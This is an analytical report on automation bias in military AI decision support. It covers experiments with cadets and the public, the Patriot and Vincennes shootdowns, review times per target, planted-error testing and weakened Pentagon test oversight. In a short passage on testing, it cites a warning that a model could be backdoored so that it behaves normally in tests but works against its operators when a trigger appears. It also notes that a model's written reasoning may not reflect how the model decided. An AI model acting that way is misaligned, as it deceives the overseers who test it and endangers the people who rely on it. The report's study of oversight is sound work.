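The count seems to include all the easier trials in which the algorithm gave advice, right or wrong. The 702 members of the public each had five easier trials, or 3,510 in total, and about 45% of trials came with advice from the algorithm, which gives roughly 1,580. The smaller percentages are therefore shares of all those trials. If the advice was wrong in half of them, the rates among trials with wrong advice are about double, close to what the paper's statistical model gives. The exact split could differ slightly, but the main finding that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public is sound. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets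 and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

The same correction raises the figures for "algorithm aversion" from 45.1% and 44.4% to about 90% and 89% of trials with right advice. These are far too high to be the rates at which people rejected good advice, because they appear to include participants who had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, but the published counts don't support that comparison.

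Relative AI reliance would be a better measure, but it requires the number of wrong first answers, which the paper's tables don't give. It can be estimated roughly by assuming that people did as well in the easier trials as in practice, when the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%. On that assumption, when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the public switched to the advice about 20% of the time and the cadets about 49%. The cadets may therefore have used right advice much better than the public, even though the two groups' percentages on the other measure are nearly identical. But the estimate is fragile, because if ten more or ten fewer of the cadets' trials had come with right advice, their figure would be about 63% or 33%.

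Practice scores also affect how much harm the switching did. The algorithm was right about half the time. A cadet who was right 77% of the time would be right in about 77% of her disagreements with it, so she had good reason to ignore it. A member of the public who was right 52% of the time would lose almost no accuracy by following it, because he was hardly more accurate himself. By Guo and colleagues' standard, the public's extra switching may therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly in this experiment, though the same habit would be worrying in people who know their job.

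### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that AI training works, but the paper itself says it cannot prove this. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. The researchers didn't assign anyone to training, though, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

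Skill at the task is the most obvious confounder. Someone who can recognise the aircraft needs advice less and is more likely to notice when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. However, five practice trials are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of skill.

The adjustment also raises a problem for the training explanation. In the same model, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI had a significant effect on following wrong advice. If the cadets did better because they knew more about AI, people with more AI background should have made fewer of these errors. The remaining difference is associated with being at West Point, and could come from military training, the academy's selection of students, or cadets taking a military exercise more seriously.

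The two groups were also surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is a fair point about the task, but a weaker one about people's willingness to believe an algorithm. The cadets who took part may also have been more conscientious than the rest, because participation was voluntary. Of the 529 invited, 45% completed the survey, in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks.

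The experiment provides stronger evidence on how people respond to a description of testing, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. This is a good habit if the description is true, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A supplier's exaggerated claims might therefore mislead cadets more than they would the public.

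The study also provides no evidence on errors of omission, because every recommendation identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and participants had no chance to reconsider when no advice arrived.

Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Older officers, sergeants and analysts who have used one tool for months may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite surveys in which US military samples trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its use and oversight. Those surveys have the same limitation as any trust questionnaire. Researchers could test training properly by randomly assigning half of a class to an AI course and giving everyone the aircraft task before and after it.

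### A simulated nuclear crisis

Decisions about nuclear strikes are harder to study. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. They read five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

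Some participants also saw a risk assessment presented as a language model's output, which Tao had written to suit the experiment. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the "AI" gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike. The table shows how many participants then launched a strike, with counts inferred from the published percentages and the total of 113.

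| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI that had made one obvious error in the first four | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

People with a reliable AI launched more than three times as often as people without one. A single earlier error brought the rate back down. This fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about constantly accurate automation.

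The experiment was small and used students, and its main result depends on 14 launches. The AI disagreed with the indicators in only one crisis, and 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Tao points out that real officials might be more careful because so much would be at stake, or less careful because of stress and years of good experience with a system.

The experiment also had no group that received advice from a human, so it can't show that people deferred to the AI because it was a machine. They might have followed a confident colleague just as readily. In another experiment, at West Point, cadets switched almost as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from the algorithm (6.1% and 6.5%).

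The experiment also measured only how people treated a warning that the evidence did not support, not how they would have treated a sound one. The people who had seen the AI fail may have become better judges of its warnings, or they may have begun to ignore them all. To find out which, a researcher would need to test people in another crisis, in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that they had missed.

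## Training, staffing and time to decide

In real wars, air-defence crews have had to tell true warnings of attack from false ones, sometimes within a minute. In 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their Patriot software reported missiles that did not exist. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though its Aegis radar was tracking the plane accurately. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because the systems work similarly but the Army and Navy trained their crews differently.

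Both systems follow rules written by engineers and use no machine learning. The software is a decision-support tool only in semi-automatic mode, where it identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Who should decide** | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine preferred decisions by people |
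| **Identifying aircraft** | Crews largely relied on the software's classification | Several qualified sailors took part, and could work manually even in an autonomous mode |
| **Training** | Rote drills, quick reactions and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment might fail |

The comparison makes it plausible that an organisation can teach its staff to over-rely on a tool, but it can't prove this, because ships and land batteries also differ in their crews, surroundings and missions. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on faulty equipment dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988.

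### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it began descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

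The battery crew checked the software's classification, but the software already used the lack of a transponder reply as one sign of a missile, so the check may have added little. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the battery crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

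The software's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The crew had followed the rules, which suggests the rules and the training were the main problem.

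*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

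The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley considers that unwarranted. The standby arrangement was a poor safeguard because the order that prepared the launchers also, in effect, authorised them to fire.

Patriot was otherwise a success in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and that none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights, but they were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. Missile warnings were much less reliable than the rate per flight suggested, because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy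 missile. That rate could reasonably lead an operator to think that the software almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile.

The crews' trust went back to the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were far fewer objects to mistake for a target. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, crews had guidance not to use this mode. They used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army also cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. Hawley had warned about over-reliance in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in this account, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the software.

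### What the Vincennes crew got wrong

In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff says that the Vincennes's Aegis system collected accurate data but was never meant to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to judge that themselves. The official inquiry therefore does not support the usual account, given earlier from Kahn and colleagues, that the crew disregarded Aegis's correct identification of Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft.

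The crew had very little time. Their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. Shortly afterwards, a sailor queried the airliner electronically and received a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the device kept querying the area around the airfield until someone adjusted it by hand. One officer suggested that the plane labelled an F-14 might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the label.

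The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and the aircraft did not answer his warnings. When it was between 12 and 15 nautical miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, but Aegis had recorded it climbing. Three others also believed it was descending, though investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire. The crew also thought the plane was flying at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

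The chairman doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome. The crew had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought they would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. He was defending the conduct of his own forces, which is a reason to treat his view with some caution. If he was right, the crew's default assumption mattered more than any single misreading.

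The Vincennes is therefore weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than is usually thought. The crew had no correct label to reject, but they acted against correct altitude data. Stress probably explains this better than distrust of the machine, and a clearer display might have helped. The chairman recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen the captain used. *Machine Failing* (2024) similarly traces the Vincennes and Patriot disasters to the way the armed forces develop and buy software, which training can only partly correct.

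### Calculating the time for each case

Air-defence crews can't choose when a missile arrives, but a targeting cell can often plan how much time its staff have for each case:

**Seconds per case = (reviewers × hours worked × share of time spent reviewing × 3,600) ÷ (cases × reviewers per case)**

Suppose six reviewers each work eight hours a day and spend three-quarters of that time on reviews. Together they have 129,600 seconds.

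| Cases a day | Time per case, one reviewer | Time per case, two reviewers | Staff needed for one ten-minute check per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 |
| 1,000 | 130 seconds | 65 seconds | 28 |
| 6,480 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 180 |

If two reviewers must split the time one would have had, adding the second is useful only if the shorter checks still catch errors. For example, two people who each spend a minute reading the same database entry may do worse than one person who spends two minutes finding a recent photograph.

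Daily averages also don't show how busy the worst hour can be. If the six reviewers work in three shifts, two are on duty at a time. If 100 of the day's 216 cases arrive in one hour and need an answer within it, each would get 54 seconds. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

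It makes sense to set the review time before the caseload. A unit could plant known errors among real cases and measure how long reviewers need per case to catch, say, nine in ten of them. That time and the number of staff then determine how many cases the unit can handle. If a commander sets the number of cases first, reviewers may not have enough time for each one.

### The 20 seconds claim

Lavender is the Israeli military's database for ranking suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that an intelligence officer had spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender nominated, mainly to check that the person was male. According to Abraham, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a nomination.

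The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on what the software did and what the army required. Even if such a rule existed, it would not show how long officers spent on each target. One officer's account is also not enough to establish what was normal across units or over the whole war.

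The officer also reported handling dozens of targets a day. Checking sixty targets for 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain such short checks, although the officer may have had a lot of other work. If the account is accurate, the more likely reason is that the army asked for so little checking, which more staff would not have changed.

Later accounts have not settled how long officers spent on each name, and Wood and colleagues (2026) still treated it as disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026) say of Gaza that decisions that once took people minutes or hours now take seconds, but they do not separate the time software needs to nominate a target from the time a person spends reviewing it. If Israel released records of when officers opened and approved each entry, those would be better evidence than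 interviews.

### Losing the skill to judge

More time helps only if reviewers can recognise errors. People who stop doing a task may gradually get worse at it, and then at judging whether a machine has done it well. Suppose an analyst stops searching images herself, and the share of wrong labels she recognises falls from 80% to 60%. Out of 50 wrong labels, she now misses 20 instead of 10. She may not notice the change, because the labels she misses look right to her.

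The most familiar evidence comes from aviation. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft, apparently without realising, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues note concerns that automation had left pilots with too little practice in flying by hand. But the crew also faced many confusing alerts, so the accident doesn't show how much lost skill contributed.

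There is less evidence from military work. Hawley argues that operators lose proficiency when they rarely control a system themselves, but he bases this on experience and other research, not on measurements of Patriot crews over time. Some of those crews may never have had the skill, because the Army moved people on before they became proficient. The remedy depends on whether the skill was lost or never learned. An analyst whose skill has faded may need a refresher, while someone who has only ever worked with the software may need months of work without it.

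Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff school, think commanders could lose moral judgement in a similar way. They draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly weighing particular situations. A commander who regularly accepts a machine's recommendations gets less of that practice, even if the recommendations are good. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. They also say that a commander who ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

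The regular tests without AI that Di Santi and Florida propose could show which skills analysts are losing. Not all of those skills are worth the effort of maintaining. Few officers need to practise calculating an aircraft's range by hand, but when the software can't distinguish a launcher from a lorry, someone has to be able to do it.

### What training can include

Hawley recommends training on "tough cases" that go beyond standard drills. After 2003, the Army added situations like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Practising known failures may therefore do little to prepare people for unfamiliar ones.

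A course for image analysts could include labels from conditions where the tool is known to be weak, such as snow. It could also plant labelling errors in ordinary images and have trainees do part of the work unaided. It should include many correct labels that look doubtful and score trainees on how often they reject correct advice, because a course made up only of the tool's errors could teach them to reject everything. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but that study could not show whether training was the reason.

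People also need permission to question a recommendation. Yee-Kuang Heng argues that challenging assumptions and groupthink becomes more important as governments use AI in decisions about military force. In a targeting cell, this could mean giving one officer on each shift the job of arguing against selected targets. A junior analyst would probably find it easier to object in that role than to interrupt a colonel uninvited.

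Kahn and colleagues propose standards that users must meet to qualify on a tool, and suggest that organisations may need to requalify users as the technology changes. Requalification would address updates that shift a tool's errors to places where users no longer check for them. They do not specify a test, but one could mix ten wrong recommendations with a larger number of right ones, and require candidates to catch at least eight of the wrong ones without rejecting too many of the right ones.

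Such a test would be imprecise. If the pass mark were eight errors caught out of ten, someone who catches 60% of errors on average would still pass about 17% of the time, while someone who catches 90% would fail about 7% of the time. More cases would make the test more precise, but candidates would still know they were being tested and might check more carefully than on an ordinary night shift. Before 2003, Patriot training focused on certifying crews, and success in rote drills became the measure of readiness. A new qualification could also come to reward rote performance if the test questions became familiar.

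### When commanders set the pace

The strongest objection to relying on training is that commanders can set a pace too fast for skill to help. An analyst with 20 seconds can't compare ten years of satellite images, however well she knows the software's weaknesses. The Wharton study also found that people under a time limit recovered from the AI's wrong answers less often. Before the strike on Minab, analysts reportedly knew that many records needed updating but ran out of time.

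This objection seems right where commanders have a choice about the pace. They can attack fewer targets on the first day, or leave out those with old evidence until someone has checked them. An analyst's qualification is of little use if she isn't allowed to delay a strike. Training can still help her decide which cases most need her time, but whoever set the number of targets is responsible for the rest.

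After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept. He also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on approving every shot, so too little trust in the software could also lead to deaths.

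When decisions have to be made that fast, people have to exercise most of the useful judgement beforehand. Before the war, planners could have narrowed the software's missile criteria to the weapons Iraq was likely to have. They could also have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Defense Science Board later recommended safe return corridors. Either step might have saved the Tornado without relying on the crew that shot it down to make a better decision within a minute.

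## Testing before use and oversight in service

Planners might have taken those precautions before the war if they had known how Patriot crews would treat a false warning. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this, because part of the danger was that crews had learned to trust it. To detect over-reliance, testers have to give a tool to the people who will use it, show them some wrong outputs and count how many they accept.

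### A pass mark for the team

Suppose an army wants to buy a tool that finds missile launchers in satellite images. The testers recruit analysts from the units that will use it, including newcomers and people on night shifts, as well as officers who will act on the analysts' reports. In a brief on how AI failures could escalate a crisis, CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing as much as possible and teaching them to identify failures.

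Before the tool enters service, analysts test it for several weeks, working full shifts at the caseload their commander expects in wartime. The test lasts this long because people check a tool's answers less after a long run of correct ones. A single afternoon would show only how analysts work when they are most careful.

The testers use images whose contents they know. In some, the tool labels a water truck as a launcher, and in others it draws no box around a real launcher. The testers keep errors close to the tool's normal rate so that the analysts don't become unusually wary. They also include errors that match what analysts expect to see. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability, and a user who shares the assumptions built into it is unlikely to notice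 the mistake.

A second group of analysts judges the same images without the tool. The table shows invented results for 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are launchers.

| | Analysts alone | Tool alone | Analysts with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers missed | 50 | 20 | 18 |
| Other vehicles reported as launchers | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| **All errors** | **74** | **60** | **54** |
| Right answers on the tool's 40 false labels | 28 | 0 | 4 |
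| Launchers found among the 20 the tool missed | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The analysts with the tool made the fewest errors, but they accepted 36 of its 40 false labels. Similar analysts without the tool identified 28 of those 40 vehicles correctly, which is strong evidence of over-reliance. If attacking a water truck is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, the total harm is 290 units without the tool and 378 with it. A buyer who looked only at the total number of errors would still accept the tool.

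The army could therefore set a pass mark for the team. It might require users to report no more false launchers than unaided analysts do, find at least a quarter of the launchers the tool misses, and reject no more than 2% of the tool's correct labels. The team in this example would fail, even though the tool would meet a 90% accuracy requirement. A better screen, more staff or a slower pace might fix that. The army should choose the figures before it sees any results, so that it is less tempted to lower them for a tool it wants.

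The comparison also has to account for time. If unaided analysts need five times as long, it makes sense to also compare what each group finds in a day.

Even if users catch all of 100 planted errors, the true share they miss could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Tests can also fail to detect sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in testing but works against its operators when a particular trigger appears in service.

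### What official guidance asks for

US law defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment works for typical military users. The definition covers the users and their workload, but it doesn't mention planting errors in a tool's output or comparing results with unaided work, so testers would have to add those steps.

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, works from a set of principles and tenets called Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes the Defense Department's 2022 plan for putting them into practice. The plan aims partly to speed up adoption by building trust and overcoming hesitancy. That is a reasonable response to algorithm aversion, but an office with this aim may be slower to look for users who trust a tool too much.

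The tenets also encourage monitoring after a tool enters service. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some in early stages. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department has reported. Still, developers have to decide early what the software will record, so it is a bad sign if officials don't know whether their project will be monitored.

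The office that should help them has few staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. The department-wide council of Responsible AI staff did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

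Britain's equivalent policy is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including software that only advises people, and requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. If a team fails its test, the result can therefore be reported to a named person. But a policy that covers everything from logistics to targeting can't set a pass mark for each tool, so the people who buy and run each one still have to set it.

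### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons. Its director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). He wrote in a memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

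A letter from members of the armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites a larger cut reported by GAO, from 126 authorised civilian posts at the testing office to 30. Some of the 126 posts were vacant, and the office had 82 civilians just before the cut. It also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but the number per civilian still rose from about three to nearly six. Some officers told GAO that they had to oversee programmes in fields where they lacked expertise.

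Many decision-support tools may never come before the Pentagon office that oversees testing. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster buying routes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

The office's legal independence is unchanged, but its position has weakened in practice. It lost its senior civilian deputies, who had given it more equal standing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. It also lost the contractors who managed its test data, and for about two months its staff could not access that data. By the end of July 2026, all of its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, so outsiders can no longer easily find its conclusions.

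Former officials disagree about how much harm the cuts to the Defense Department's testing office will do. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, others accepted that the cuts could speed up weapons delivery but feared losing independent oversight. For decision-support tools, the second group has the better argument. A service that has bought a tool usually wants it to pass, and over-reliance is easy to miss unless someone looks for it. The Air Force, for instance, assessed the plans in its own DASH experiments.

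### What logs can show

Once a tool is in service, its software can record every recommendation, whether the user accepted it, how long she spent on it and which sources she opened. The most obvious figure to watch is the override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that users reject. In the notation used earlier, where p is the tool's accuracy, d the share of errors users catch and w the share of correct advice they reject, it is:

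**Override rate = (1 − p)d + pw**

An override rate of 2% could mean that the tool is right 98% of the time and users catch every error. It could also mean that the tool is right 90% of the time and users catch only one error in five. Neither the supplier nor the unit's commander can tell which from the override rate alone. A high rate is also ambiguous, because the tool may be poor or users may be rejecting good advice.

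Other records help to separate the possibilities. In this invented month, two analysts have the same override rate.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reviewed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Labels rejected | 80 (2%) | 80 (2%) |
| Median review time | 4 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Source image opened | 6% | 70% |
| Planted errors caught | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Carla's short review times are a reason to look more closely, but they don't prove that she was careless, since some labels are obvious at a glance. Long review times can mislead too, because an analyst may leave a case open while she answers the phone. If supervisors reward long reviews, analysts will probably leave more cases open.

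The unit's supervisor is best placed to act on changes within a shift, such as review times that fall sharply after midnight. If rejections cluster on one type of vehicle in every unit, the developer needs to know, because the model probably has a fault. Logs can also show what a user saw when a decision went wrong, if they preserve the screen as it was at the time. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the US National Archives already advises agencies to keep AI results as records if they rely on them to make decisions.

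### Planted errors in daily work

The last row of the table requires cases whose answers the unit already knows. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the software displays a notice that the object was artificial.

Airport screeners have to find planted images of weapons themselves, so the method mainly measures what they miss. A targeting cell would also need to plant wrong recommendations, to see whether analysts reject them. A planted target must never reach a weapon, so the software would have to withdraw it as soon as the analyst accepted or rejected it. To test for errors of omission, the cell could show analysts old images with the tool's boxes removed. Hiding a box in a live image would be too dangerous, because the analyst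 might miss a real launcher.

Results for one analyst are imprecise. An analyst who catches 80% of errors on average will usually catch between 13 and 19 of 20 planted errors. With ten such analysts and 200 planted errors, the unit's catch rate should fall between about 74% and 86%. Planted errors are therefore more useful for deciding whether a unit has too many cases than for punishing individuals. If the unit's catch rate falls, its commander can reduce the caseload or add staff, and the training officer can see which errors people miss.

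Testing analysts with planted errors can overstate how well they catch real ones if the planted errors are easy to recognise, perhaps because they all come from the same old collection. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep analysts alert. This is useful, but it means the catch rate doesn't show how analysts would behave without planted cases.

### Certification after updates

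CSET recommends regularly certifying units that use decision-support tools, in addition to qualifying individual operators, much as pilots and gun crews have to requalify from time to time. It also recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and testers, who could spot problems that a single unit would miss.

Certifying a whole unit can reveal faults that individual exams would miss, such as a night shift with nobody qualified to question a label. But the certification is no longer reliable once an update shifts the tool's errors to places analysts have stopped checking. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a Pentagon instruction of September 2026 that ties operational evaluation to the automated process developers use to release new software. An automated check can run a new model on thousands of images overnight, but it doesn't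 test how analysts will use the results, so a large change in the pattern of errors would still call for a short test with people.

Someone has to decide which changes to a tool are large enough to require retesting it with its users. One option is to retest whenever the new version's compatibility with the old one, as Bansal and colleagues measure it, falls below a set level. The programme office would need the power to keep the old version running until the users pass the test with the new one. Otherwise, a unit that failed would have to choose between using the new version anyway and having no tool.

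### Incident reports and responsible-AI officers

CSET also recommends that units appoint responsible-AI officers, modelled on the safety officers who already deal with accidents. The officers appointed would teach colleagues about the tools, record software flaws and user mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. Such an officer might have heard about the 2019 remark on the school in Minab and asked why the analyst's tool did not feed the official database.

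Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But they depend on someone noticing the problem, so they are a poor way to find wrong labels that everyone believed. The number of reports can also mislead, since a rise may mean either that the tool has got worse or that people have become more willing to report. Near misses and cases in which users rejected correct advice are also worth recording, because if reports cover only wrongful attacks, armed forces may learn to distrust their tools more than they should.

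An officer who reports on her own unit may hesitate to embarrass the commander who writes her appraisal. CSET's higher authority would help if it sat outside that chain of command and had enough people to read the reports. If each of the Pentagon's 378 AI uses produced one report a month, the three people in the Responsible AI Division would each have 126 to read every month. They would probably need to send most reports back to the developers and keep only the serious ones.

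### Does Directive 3000.09 apply?

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, officials have given these tools too little attention because they assume that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact.

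The directive's wording mostly supports them. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes it as covering "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". A platform that ranks targets at a headquarters is not a weapon system in the ordinary sense. However, the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator, who then selects one. The same vision model could fall under the directive on an armed drone and outside it in Maven. That distinction is becoming hard to defend, because Maven users can order a strike from the screen that shows the recommendation.

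A tool outside the directive is still subject to the law of war, which applies to every attack, and to the Pentagon's ethical principles, which apply to all its AI. But the tool does not have to meet the directive's more specific requirements, which include realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI recommended the target. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, lawyers would have to review the tools themselves, and the software would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning.

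Logging seems the easiest of these to justify, because it takes users almost no time and would help investigators answer many of the questions about Minab. By contrast, reviewing every target at each of five stages, at three minutes per review and 1,000 targets a day, would take 250 hours of staff time each day. Records of a language model's reasoning are less helpful than they sound, since the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

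The Pentagon may revise its policy. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. His examples were machines that hunt for sea mines and interceptors that destroy missiles within 90 seconds of launch. A revision based on these examples would not change how the policy treats decision-support tools. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also calls for an update, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

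### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for training so that people who use military AI or approve its use, including commanders as well as analysts, understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it treats automation bias as a matter of training, even though a government could train everyone well and still give them only 20 seconds per target.

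The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva deal with weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. States there have been working on a possible agreement, and their group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Even a strong treaty would probably not cover a tool whose recommendations a person approves, however quickly. Decision-support tools fit better in the broader discussion of military AI that the UN General Assembly opened with a resolution in December 2024.

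### Congress in 2026

Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. It also requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more funding for tests before the framework is ready. A framework for assessing models would also need to cover the people who use them.

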